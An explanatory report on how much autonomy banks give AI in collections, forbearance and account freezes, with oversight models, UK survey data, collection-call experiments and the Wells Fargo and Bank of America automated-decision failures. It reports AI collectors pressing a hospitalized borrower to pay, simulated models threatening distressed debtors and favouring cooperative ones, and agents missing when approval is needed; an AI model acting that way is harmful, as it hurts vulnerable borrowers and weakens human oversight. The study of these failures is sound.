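# Autonomy levels in bank AI: when customer service, collections and compliance decisions can run without human review

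## What banks let AI decide, and how autonomy is graded

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, chase late payments and screen accounts for fraud and money laundering. In most of this work, the software prepares something, such as a summary or a draft reply, and an employee decides what to do with it. Some newer systems are AI agents, which use an AI model to pursue a goal in several steps and can use tools, for instance to change a customer record. A bank can let an agent finish a task without anyone approving each step. Researchers and regulators use a scale of autonomy levels to grade how much such a system does by itself. The level affects whether anyone at the bank reviews a decision about a customer before it takes effect.

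### One missed payment

Take a customer who has a car loan and a current account at the same bank. Her employer cuts her hours and she misses an instalment. Over the following months the bank has to decide:

- when to contact her, how often, and by text, letter or phone
- what to say, and how to answer when she writes back
- whether to offer her easier terms, and which ones
- whether to freeze or close her account, perhaps because a relative abroad sends her money towards the loan and the bank's screening software flags the transfer as possible money laundering
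- whether to repossess the car.

Collections is the work of recovering late payments. It starts with reminders and can end in repossession or legal action. Forbearance means easier terms for a borrower in difficulty, such as a payment pause or a loan modification that spreads the debt over more years. A well-chosen pause lets a borrower keep the car she drives to work and repay the bank later. But a pause does not cancel the debt, and interest often keeps running, so a badly chosen one can leave her owing more than before. Collections staff therefore have to ask for payment and find out why it has not come, often in the same phone call. Account freezes are usually handled by a separate compliance team, which follows different rules and may know nothing about the loan.

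### The five levels

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) adopted this scale in July 2026 for a study of AI in retail finance. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, commissioned the study.

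The "user" here is whoever gives the agent its task. In collections, the user is a bank employee and the task is about the borrower. In some of the examples in Mills's report, the customer instead approves each step of a switch between savings accounts. That is a different safeguard, because a customer who clicks "agree" has not checked the bank's reasoning.

At L1 the employee is the operator. A collections officer runs the case, asks the AI to summarize the account or draft a letter, then corrects the draft and sends it. The AI may make suggestions but acts only when the officer tells it to. The customer would notice little, except perhaps a quicker reply.

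At L2, the officer and the agent collaborate. The agent drafts a plan for contacting the customer, and the officer rewrites it. While the officer is on the phone asking about her hours, the agent calculates what three different repayment plans would cost, so the officer has the figures ready during the call. The officer can see all of the agent's work and take over any part of it.

At L3, the agent takes the lead. It plans the contacts, sends the reminders, reads the borrower's answers and consults the officer along the way, for example on whether a three-month pause is sensible for someone whose working hours may come back. In Feng and colleagues' version, the officer can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work. Most of what the customer receives now comes from software, though a person has had a say in the terms. Mills is less consistent about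 this level. In one of his tables the AI recommends and the human decides, while in a figure the AI leads and the human gives guidance. A bank that describes its forbearance tool as L3 could mean either arrangement, and the two are very different for the borrower.

At L4 the officer only approves. The agent handles the case and turns to a person when it gets stuck or when the next step needs approval. The bank might require approval for any pause longer than two months, for a freeze and for repossession. The agent does everything else without review. The customer could get from the first reminder to an agreed one-month pause without any employee having read her file, and she would notice human involvement mainly as delays. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and approve requests without checking them,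 and that agents may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

At L5 the agent decides on the contacts, the terms, the freeze and the repossession, while staff observe by reading the activity logs. Feng and colleagues give the user no control at this level except an emergency switch that stops everything. They expect the risks to outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them, but they allow that human intervention could make the result worse in some very complex tasks. In Mills's milder version, the system acts within preset limits and people step in when it leaves them. One of his examples is an AI that resolves customers' service requests from start to finish while humans review quality checks and complaints. That version fits a bank better, since a bank has to deal with complaints anyway. Our customer would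 get an answer at any hour and would deal with a person only if she objected to the answer.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can run at L2 if its developers make it consult the user constantly, and a less capable one can run at L5 on a narrow task. A bank can therefore run the same model at several levels within a single case, with reminders at L5, payment pauses at L4 and repossession at L1. Customers and regulators learn rather little from a single grade for "the collections agent" and need one for each decision.

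They also propose a test to measure the level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the pass mark, they add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The grade depends on how much help it needed. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model or its tools. For collections, the difficulty is the pass mark, because an agent could do well on a thousand ordinary arrears cases and badly on the twenty in which the borrower is ill or bereaved. Mills argues more generally that good average performance does not establish reliability in the cases that matter most to consumers.

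### Automation without autonomy

A decision can reach a customer with no human involvement and still involve little autonomy. For example, a bank's system might refuse a new loan to anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. Nobody reads the application, but the system only applies a fixed rule. Mills uses a similar example, an automatic loan assessment, to distinguish automation from autonomy. He argues that adding AI to a process that already ran without people barely changes its autonomy, because the human's role stays the same. Genuine agents choose how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask for help. Mills adds that firms increasingly apply the word "agentic" to old rule-based workflows that do none of this.

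The two properties tend to go wrong in different ways. If someone enters the wrong date in a rule that charges late fees, every borrower on that product pays a fee too early. This is a systematic error, which gives the same wrong result in every case of a certain kind. It can do great damage, but it leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and the bank can correct the affected cases in bulk. An agent that settles payment pauses by reading borrowers' messages can treat borrowers inconsistently, giving two people with the same income and arrears different terms because they worded their requests differently. Mills notes that AI models may answer similar questions differently, which is tolerable in drafting but much harder to defend when a firm has to show why it treated two customers differently. Agents can also make systematic errors, since thousands of conversations may run on one model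 and one set of instructions.

### Where a person comes in

"Human oversight" covers five arrangements that protect the customer to very different degrees. In one of them, live supervision (often called "human on the loop"), an employee watches the system at work and can stop it but does not approve each action.

| Form of review | When a person looks | In the late-payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action takes effect, every time | An officer must authorise the repossession |
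| Review by exception | When a case meets a set trigger | She mentions illness, and the case goes to an officer |
| Sampling review | Afterwards, on a fraction of completed cases | A team leader reads two in every hundred conversations |
| Review on request | Afterwards, because the customer asks | She disputes the refusal of a pause, and an officer reconsiders it |

Strictly, "human in the loop" means prior approval, though firms use the phrase for almost anything in the table. Only prior approval guarantees that a person sees the customer's case before the bank acts. Review by exception depends on the trigger. If she writes that she is "not managing at the moment" and the system looks only for words like "illness" or "redundancy", no one will review her case. Sampling helps the bank measure how its system is performing, but will probably never include her file. It is also poor at finding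 inconsistent treatment, because each conversation can look reasonable until someone compares it with another. Review on request reaches the person with a grievance, provided she knows she can ask and has the energy to do so while behind on a loan.

Banks have reasons to want less prior approval. It is slow, and it may be weaker than it looks because, as Mills warns, reviewers can be overloaded, short of information or too ready to accept the model's output. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms at its late 2025 roundtables said agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, partly agreed in a speech covered in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could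 Need New Rules*. She called reliance on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that more sophisticated governance may be needed. She was discussing market stability, so her remark does not settle how much human review a borrower in arrears should get.

### Reversibility and harm

The autonomy level alone is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. A reminder sent at L5 to a customer who paid yesterday irritates her, and the bank has to apologize. If an officer approves a repossession at L4 based on a wrong balance, she can lose her car and then her job. For this reason, Mills expects firms to sort tasks by risk, automating routine, easily reversed ones and putting stronger controls on actions that are high in value or materially affect the customer's outcome.

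A bank can sometimes reverse a decision without undoing the harm to the customer. Staff can lift an account freeze in a minute, with no change to the bank's books, but if the freeze lasts over the first of the month, the customer's rent payment can bounce. Waiting for a person to approve the freeze is also risky, because if the transfer really is the proceeds of fraud, the money may leave within an hour. A bank could reasonably let software impose a short hold at once and require a person to confirm it within hours.

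A list of actions that need approval does not catch an agent's failure to offer forbearance. An L4 agent asks for approval before it takes a consequential action. If it never offers a borrower a pause in payments, there is no action to approve, and the case looks like ordinary collections until the car is repossessed. To catch such cases, the bank would need to trigger a review when there are signs of hardship, or review a sample of the cases in which the agent offered nothing.

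Banks can also limit harm by restricting the tools they give an agent. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends heavily on tools. For example, an agent that can send messages and look up balances but has no access to the function that freezes accounts cannot freeze one, even if it runs unsupervised for days.

### How far banks have gone

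The best recent figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey that the central bank has run with the FCA. It appeared on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and 80% of those had deployed agents, with another 14% planning to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which a firm can appear more than once:

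| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The survey did not use the five levels, but decision support corresponds roughly to L1 to L3, conditional autonomy to L4 and the last row to L5. The 46% are harder to place, since an agent that only follows predefined rules may be automated without being very autonomous. The 2% does not measure the share of firms that let decisions run without human review, because fixed-rule systems also make decisions without review and need not be agents.

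Firms use agents less with customers than in the back office. DIGIT reports that 16% of the 105 firms had agents for automated customer communications, and 34% had or planned them. No more than 9% had or planned agents that approve customer outcomes, initiate payments or execute trades. So an agent might well write our customer's reminder, but agents that grant or refuse the payment pause are still rare.

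A worldwide 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) found a similar pattern, with 52% of firms using agentic AI, though that figure seems to include pilots. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon puts the share past the pilot stage at around 21% and thinks these firms are mostly fintechs with specialised products. According to Mills, customer support was the leading front-office use, at 74%.

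Much of this software comes from outside the bank. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 33% and 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54%. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider. In the Cambridge survey, CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of firms in the industry used workflows built on external models, and 76% used OpenAI's models. An outage at one supplier could stop the collections agents of several banks at once, and a supplier's update could change how an agent answers borrowers without any change by the bank.

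Firms understand the AI they buy less well than the AI they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built and 24% for AI they had bought. Controls were also stronger before launch than after it. DIGIT reports that only about half of firms used ongoing monitoring, and only about half used periodic review. This is a poor basis for higher autonomy, because most of the checking at L4 and L5 has to happen after launch.

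Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that both the respondents and the questions changed after 2024, so the rise from 75% to 86% using AI is only a rough guide to growth. The respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 2% of the 105 firms is only two firms. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten firms reporting the most systems accounted for 43% of all AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so a few large institutions strongly influence any figure based on the number of systems.

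## AI callers that collect late payments: the field experiments

Much of the evidence on how real borrowers respond to AI in collections comes from two experiments. At an online lender in China, software phoned borrowers and collected less than human callers did. At a debt collection agency in the Netherlands, an algorithm chose whom to call, people made the calls, and repayment rose. Lenders can also let software agree on repayment terms with borrowers, but the evidence on that comes from simulations.

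### The lender and its callers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese non-bank lender that makes unsecured loans to online shoppers, mostly at 24% a year, the legal maximum. Its customers are young and owe little, with a median late payment of 654 yuan (about $92).

The company starts phoning on the second day after a missed due date. It employs more than 2,000 human callers, whose pay depends partly on what they collect. Early in a case, a caller who gets a promise to pay keeps the case for one more day and is credited with any payment that arrives in time. If the caller gets no promise, the case goes to someone else the next morning.

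The AI callers that the company introduced in 2018 were automated but had very little autonomy. The software recognized what a borrower said and sorted it into one of seven types of response, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt. It then answered from a script, in a voice that borrowers could easily tell was synthetic. It asked for payment within two hours and could extend the deadline to the end of the day, but no later. The sample scripts contain no offer of a payment plan or a pause.

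Choi and colleagues used cases that entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022 and followed each for about a year. First-time late payers always got a human caller, so the results apply to people who were late at least twice.

### Small debts: software throughout

The lender left repeat late payers to the software almost permanently if they had 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left to repay. People took over all the larger debts by day six. A borrower with 299 yuan left is much like one with 301, so if repayment jumps at the 300-yuan line, the lender's rule is the likely cause. Choi and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, on about a million cases and checked that borrowers just above and below the line had similar ages, education and credit scores.

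The researchers measured the money collected per 100 yuan overdue, discounting later payments because the lender could have lent the money out again. By day 30 the software had collected 73.3 yuan and the human callers 82.4. After a year the figures were 82.8 and 87.5. The gap mostly closed among borrowers with good credit scores, perhaps because they needed only a reminder, but stayed widest among those with poor scores.

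Besides sounding different, the human callers phoned two to four times as often as the software in the first 25 days, and after day five they made many more calls to borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. Later they called less, while the software kept phoning almost twice a day for a year, which may be why it partly caught up. The early gaps measured between the two probably understate the real difference, because software also handled about 80% of the debts just above the line on days two and three.

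### Larger debts: people take over on day six

The lender ran a randomized experiment on debts above 300 yuan. Each month it picked a random 10% of the customers who were late for the second time. Half of them got calls from humans throughout. The other half got calls from the software on days two to five and from humans starting on day six. The experiment gave Choi and colleagues 147,424 cases, with an average of 1,523 yuan overdue.

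The table shows how much less the lender had collected, per 100 yuan overdue, when it used the software.

| Days past due | Small debts, software throughout | Larger debts, software on days 2–5 only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 360 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

On larger debts, the software collected a third less than human callers on the first day of calls and about a quarter less by day five. People then took over the software's borrowers and closed most of the gap within five days. After a year, the lender had collected 80.2 of every 100 yuan owed by borrowers who started with the software and 80.9 of every 100 owed by those who started with human callers. The relative difference of about 1% is small for the lender. It is surprising mainly because it remained after nearly a year of human calls.

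The same borrowers also missed more of their later payments. Of those who had started with the software, 62.7% missed the next monthly instalment, compared with 60.4% of those who had spoken only to people. Twelve months later, the figures were 50.5% and 49.2%. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the software alienated borrowers from the company. Another possible explanation is that borrowers in the software group learned that a few days' delay brought only automated calls, since the lender generally kept borrowers in the same group the next time they were late.

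Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does lasting damage by looking at borrowers whose first human call came on a weekend or who started with a junior caller. On day two, these borrowers paid 1.5 and 1.1 yuan less per 100, respectively, and both groups caught up within days. But the software's shortfall that day was much larger, at 8.8 yuan, so an equally ineffective human caller might have done the same long-term damage, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

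Human callers also cost more. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the difference between human and AI callers on debts of around 300 yuan was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, human callers remained slightly better value when cases were weighted by the amount overdue. The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing callers, and of developing the software.

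### Do promises to a machine bind less?

Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine. They compared the first call each borrower answered on day two.

| | Software | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid the same day, after promising | 34% | 54% |
| Paid the same day, without promising | 22% | 28% |
| All who paid the same day | 27% | 45% |

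Most of the gap in same-day payment arises because borrowers who promised the software they would pay were less likely to do so than those who promised a person. If the software had obtained promises as often as people did, and nothing else had changed, same-day payment would have risen only from 27% to about 30%. If the borrowers who promised the software had also paid as often as those who promised a person, it would have reached about 43%. This fits the idea that borrowers feel less bound by a promise made to software.

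However, human callers also followed up sooner after a promise. When they called again the same day, they typically did so after about an hour and a half, compared with about three and a half hours for the software. In the first 15 minutes, borrowers who had promised the software they would pay were no less likely to do so than those who had promised a person, but a gap in favor of human callers grew during the day. Faster follow-up would produce that pattern, although a weak promise might also take a few hours to weaken further. Choi and colleagues estimate that the software's slower follow-up explains only about 1.4 yuan of the 8.8-yuan shortfall on day two. They had to extrapolate from differences among human callers, all of whom tended to follow up much faster than the software.

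The software recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, whereas a human caller could also count an agreement to pay by the end of the next day. That makes the human callers' same-day results more impressive. But borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised a machine may differ from those who promised a person. The software's calls were also shorter, averaging 28 seconds against 47 for human callers. The promise explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate it from the effects of a brief scripted call and a slow follow-up.

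### Voice agents since 2022

The calls in the lottery are now about four to five years old. The lender upgraded its software five times during the study, mainly to improve speech recognition and understanding. The biggest improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 yuan per 100, but human callers then collected less on day six because the easier borrowers had already paid. The upgrade did not measurably reduce the long-term shortfall. A current voice agent built on a large language model might perform differently, because it can compose an answer to whatever the borrower says.

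Newer voice agents have done well at interviewing job applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Interviews by the AI led to 12% more job offers than those by human recruiters, so software can now run a structured conversation at least as well as many recruiters. Unlike job applicants, though, few borrowers in arrears want to have the conversation, so the result may not carry over to collections.

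A more human voice might not be enough. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an AI caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was an AI.

Several large Indian lenders already use voice agents in collections. Varier, in *Large NBFCs scale AI adoption across acquisition, underwriting & servicing*, reports that L&T Finance, a non-bank lender, has an AI agent that makes collection calls in 11 languages. Bajaj Finance, another non-bank lender, planned more than 800 autonomous agents across its departments, including debt management. Its managing director, Rajeev Jain, said that 30% of its outbound voice agents were now AI, at a third of the cost, according to Mint's *Bajaj Finance sees AI-led gains for customers, staff in FY27*. The 30% figure is not specific to collections.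 Tata Capital said it had deployed voice-based agents in sales, customer service and collections, according to Outlook Business' *From Call Centres to Credit Underwriting*. Business Standard's *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put AI at the core* (November 2026) described Indian fintechs using AI for tasks from credit decisions to debt collection. Mohan (2026), in *Debt collection has a new account book*, expects stricter consent rules to reshape debt collection in India.

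These companies have mostly talked about cost and volume. Their statements don't show which terms an AI agent may settle alone, whether borrowers repay more than they would have with a human caller, or how often borrowers complain. CreditNirvana (2026), which sells collections software, claims that its product completes 60–70% of collection "journeys" without human intervention, but a journey could be as simple as a borrower paying after one reminder.

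For now, the evidence supports letting software make routine reminder calls, particularly about small sums. It gives less support for leaving unpaid debts to software for weeks, since the lender in China did much better once people took over.

### Less shame, but less empathy

Some borrowers may find software easier to talk to. For *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), Goetze, Clajus and Stricker asked 3,514 people, mostly from eleven European countries, to read the script of a phone call about an unpaid bill. They randomly assigned about half to read a call with a human representative and the rest to read a call with an AI assistant. Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin debt collector that may benefit from favourable findings about automation.

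An estimated 19% of people felt judged by the human and 11% by the AI, after adjustment for age, gender and country. The difference was larger among older participants. More people felt understood by the human than by the AI (79% against 75%), and slightly more rated the human call as fair (90% against 87%). They trusted the information from both almost equally. Participants in Poland found the human much more empathetic, but there was no significant difference in France and Portugal.

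These people were imagining a call, and many may never have dealt with a debt collector. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* (2026) describes a mild scenario in which the debtor had bought Bluetooth headphones, phoned the agency to ask for instalments and got them in both versions. The debtor waited ten minutes for the human and ten seconds for the AI, which could easily explain the AI's slightly better efficiency rating. People might rate an AI differently if it rang them at work or refused to let them pay in instalments.

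Borrowers who feel less shame with an AI caller may also repay less. Choi and colleagues point to research showing that people dislike being caught in a moral lapse by a person more than by a machine, but neither study tested whether this applies to debt. An AI assistant could still be useful to someone too ashamed to phone a person, provided it has something to offer her.

### Choosing whom to call

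In the Dutch experiment, a collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups in June 2020 (Zhou, 2024, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*). An algorithm decided on the calls to 3,954 of them, and collection officers decided on the calls to the other 3,885. The same team of human agents phoned both groups. By the end of the process, the algorithm's group had repaid at a higher rate and received fewer calls. Zhou's registry entry for the trial doesn't give the size of either effect, so a bank cannot use it to estimate what it would gain.

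The algorithm found useful signals in collectors' notes about borrowers. A lender that replaced its callers with software would stop producing those notes, and call transcripts might not work as well. The quality of the conversation matters too. In *Personal Communication in an Automated World*, Laudenbach and Siegel found that late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank employee were significantly more likely to resolve the debt than those who did not, and that a likeable voice helped.

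The topics a caller raises may also affect repayment. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Boltz, 2024), a commentary for bankruptcy lawyers on the Dutch research, highlights the finding that discussing the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment. The Chinese software's script mentioned those consequences repeatedly.

The Dutch gain may not carry over to every lender. The Chinese company's research suggested that skill in picking cases did little to explain why some of its human callers did better than others. Its callers also worked on cases only days old, which had less history to learn from.

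Still, the case for high autonomy is strongest for scheduling calls. A badly timed call does little harm, and most borrowers benefit from fewer calls. The main danger is that an algorithm trained to predict repayment will pass over people who cannot pay, some of whom most need to hear about a payment pause. A bank could let the algorithm schedule ordinary calls without approval and have staff regularly review a sample of the borrowers it never selects.

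The case for letting AI collect debts without human review is weaker when the algorithm also chooses how harshly to pursue a borrower. In *When Less Is More*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied machine learning to microloan collection, where collectors usually follow a strict sequence of harsh actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the debt. The lender cannot undo that disclosure, even if it later stops calling the borrower.

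### Agreeing the terms

Earlier dialogue systems for debt collection could only track information and send reminders, according to *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025). Language models can also negotiate terms. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues tested 16 of them as collectors. Another model played the debtors, following 1,000 invented profiles based on patterns in real collection conversations.

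The models reached an agreement in about 65% of negotiations on average, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in 89%. They often conceded too much, offering large discounts or accepting small upfront payments to get a deal. Some also stressed legal consequences without acknowledging that the debtor was in distress. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may negotiate better.

The differences between debtors are more worrying for a bank. The models reached agreement with 86% of cooperative debtors and 53% of confrontational ones. The two groups may also have differed in their finances, but a bank would struggle to defend refusing a plan because the customer was rude. Debtors whom the researchers classed as helpless usually got an agreement, but their plans scored lowest on long-term affordability, at 91% against 95% overall. An agent can therefore be too generous to debtors in general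 and still give helpless ones plans they are less able to keep.

In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection*, John McNamara, a former senior official at the US consumer finance regulator who now works for a collections-software company, counts optimizing payment plans among the less risky uses of AI because it involves analysis and no direct contact with the customer. He is warier of outbound voice bots, partly because US law restricts calls with artificial voices and partly because software may miss the legal significance of something a borrower says. His view of payment plans makes sense for a tool that recommends a plan to an officer. It is much less convincing for an agent that both calculates the plan and commits the borrower to it, since the terms can affect her for years.

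Few firms in the UK survey had gone that far or planned to. Without a field experiment, a bank has little basis for letting an AI agent negotiate freely. It could reasonably let the agent offer borrowers who clearly qualify a standard plan from a short approved list, and have an officer decide everything else, including every refusal.

### Repayment and fair treatment

Both field experiments measured success by what borrowers repaid. By that measure, a payment counts as a success even if the borrower skipped the rent to make it, and a suitable payment pause counts as a failure. The problem shows in the Chinese software's sample script, which suggested that a borrower with no money borrow from family and friends. When another borrower said he was in hospital, the software expressed sympathy and then asked, "could you repay it now?"

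Before April 2022, human callers phoned borrowers' emergency contacts much more often than the software did in the first four days. The lender then stopped all such calls before day five. The software's shortfall through day four fell from 13.3 to 9.4 yuan per 100, apparently because some of the human callers' advantage had come from embarrassing borrowers in front of their parents and colleagues.

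Lower repayment also does not mean that the software treated borrowers better. Those who paid late owed extra interest and fees of 0.1% a day, and after 90 days the lender reported them to credit agencies. To judge fairness, researchers would need to know which borrowers mentioned hardship, what terms they qualified for and what the caller offered them. Repayment figures can look good even when borrowers are wrongly denied forbearance, because some who should have had a pause will find the money anyway.

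## Automated decisions that went wrong at Wells Fargo and Bank of America

For about eight years, Wells Fargo refused easier mortgage terms to some borrowers who qualified for them, because a tool that assessed their cases got one number wrong. More than a thousand of these borrowers lost their homes. During the pandemic, a fraud filter at Bank of America froze accounts that held unemployment benefits. Both tools predated today's AI agents, followed fixed rules and had very little autonomy. Their errors were systematic, so customers in the same position got the same wrong answer.

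### The attorneys' fees error

In 2009 the US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to help people keep their homes after the financial crisis. Wells Fargo and other companies that handled mortgage payments earned $1,000 for each permanent loan modification and had to follow the Treasury's rules on who qualified. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to apply these rules. One of the tool's inputs was foreclosure attorneys' fees, and HAMP capped the amount that could be counted.

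The tool overstated this cost. The borrowers said it did so by adding the cap to the actual fees instead of using the cap as a limit, according to a 2022 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* If the cap was $2,000 and the attorneys had charged $1,500, the tool would, by their account, have counted $3,500 instead of $1,500. The extra cost could lead to a refusal for a borrower who qualified.

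Wells Fargo never charged borrowers the inflated fees, according to its quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2018). The fees appeared only in the calculation, so borrowers could not have found the mistake on a bill.

### How the count grew

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018, reporting that an internal review had found it and that the bank had corrected it in October 2015. Three months after this disclosure, the bank raised its estimate of the number of people affected (Fortune, 2018). *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a page by a law firm that represents borrowers, quotes the new filing. According to the filing, a wider review had found related errors in the maximum fees. These errors lasted from March 2010 until the bank introduced new controls in April 2018.

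More borrowers turned up during the class action. In October 2020 the court approved a settlement for 505 people who had lost their homes, and shortly afterwards the bank identified another 741. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported a much larger total in a December 2022 order (CFPB, 2022).

| Source | Wrongly refused or not offered help | Of these, lost their homes |
|---|---|---|
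| Bank's filing, August 2018 | about 625 customers | about 400 |
| Bank's filing, November 2018 | 870 cases | about 545 |
| Class action, 2020 to 2022 | not counted | 1,246 |
| CFPB order, December 2022 | about 3,200 accounts | no separate figure |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the CFPB's total covers all "incorrect loss-mitigation outcomes" that the error caused. Still, the bank needed several attempts over more than two years just to identify the people who had lost their homes, so even a systematic error can be slow to correct in bulk.

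The bank first set aside $8 million, but the CFPB put the eventual compensation at about $77.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per account. The two class settlements for people who had lost their homes came to $18.5 million and $21.9 million, the second including legal costs. A separate class action, *Ryder v Wells Fargo* (2022), covered about 3,000 homeowners who said they had been denied a trial modification because of the same error. It ended in a $12 million settlement, of which $9 million went to the homeowners, according to HousingWire. Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The CFPB also fined the bank $1.7 billion for a long list of practices that included this error.

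Alicia Hernandez, who brought the first class action, owned a condominium in New Jersey and defaulted around 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo denied her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it sent her a check for about $15,000 and a letter explaining that it had denied the modification because of a miscalculation.

When the error became public, Wells Fargo maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the refusals and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018). The bank's argument has some merit because some borrowers would have fallen behind again on a modified loan and lost their homes anyway, so the number of foreclosures is an upper limit on the number the error caused. But because of the error, these borrowers were refused a chance to keep their homes that they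 qualified for.

### Who could have caught it

An employee who had to approve every refusal would probably have approved these, because the tool produced a plausible fee and a clear result. To notice that the fee was wrong, the employee would have had to recalculate it from the attorneys' invoices.

Review by exception would have worked much better with the right trigger. If the borrowers are right about how the error happened, the tool's figure exceeded the cap whenever there were any legal costs. A simple rule that sent such cases to an employee would have caught the first one in 2010, without anyone having to read the other files.

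Outside testers looked for wrongful refusals while the error was still occurring. Under a national settlement over mortgage abuses, staff from the accounting firm McGladrey spent about 6,850 hours over six months testing Wells Fargo's loans on 20 measures. The *Compliance Scorecard* (2014) shows that the bank passed the test for incorrect modification denials, which allowed an error rate of up to 5%. A few hundred wrong refusals among many correct ones could stay below that threshold, and sampling can miss a rare error for a long time. Testers would also have repeated the mistake if they accepted the fee from the bank's own system. The bank failed only one measure, the deadline for collecting borrowers' documents, with an error rate of 7.84%. Missed deadlines are easier to detect than incorrect fees because they show up in the dates in a file.

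Review on request was also unlikely to catch the error, because a refused borrower who complained would have had to dispute a number she had never seen.

People at the bank found the error in late 2013. According to the CFPB, they reviewed it, concluded that it had not affected anyone's chances of a modification and tried to correct the calculation. Hernandez lost her home between the error's discovery and March 2018, when the bank found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers.

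In 2013, the bank needed to run every past refusal through the tool again with the correct fee and see which results changed. That is fairly easy with a fixed-rule tool, which gives the same answer for the same inputs. It would be harder with an agent built on a language model, because an answer might change on the second run for reasons unrelated to the fee. A bank that gives such decisions to an agent should keep the calculation in ordinary software that it can rerun.

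Between March 2013 and October 2014, a mistake similar to the fee error in Wells Fargo's loan-decision software caused escrow miscalculations in 76,720 accounts and about 184 wrongful refusals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported this finding in 2016. From 2013 to 2018, the bank also failed to consider about 190 borrowers for a modification because it had mistakenly listed them as dead. After the escrow finding, the bank had good reason to check the other inputs to its modification decisions, and US supervisors had urged banks in guidance since 2011 to validate their models. HousingWire reported that borrowers in the second class action alleged the bank had never audited the software against the government's requirements.

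### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America's filter rejected far more people in a few months. In 2020 the bank had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid cards. When a cardholder reported a payment she had not made, US law required the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. Until September 2020, an investigator might compare where the withdrawal was made with where the cardholder lived, check cash machine footage or phone her for more information.

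Reports surged over the summer. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators on September 28, 2020. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account without further investigation. The CFPB did not name the indicators in its findings, but its officials called them a "simple set of flags".

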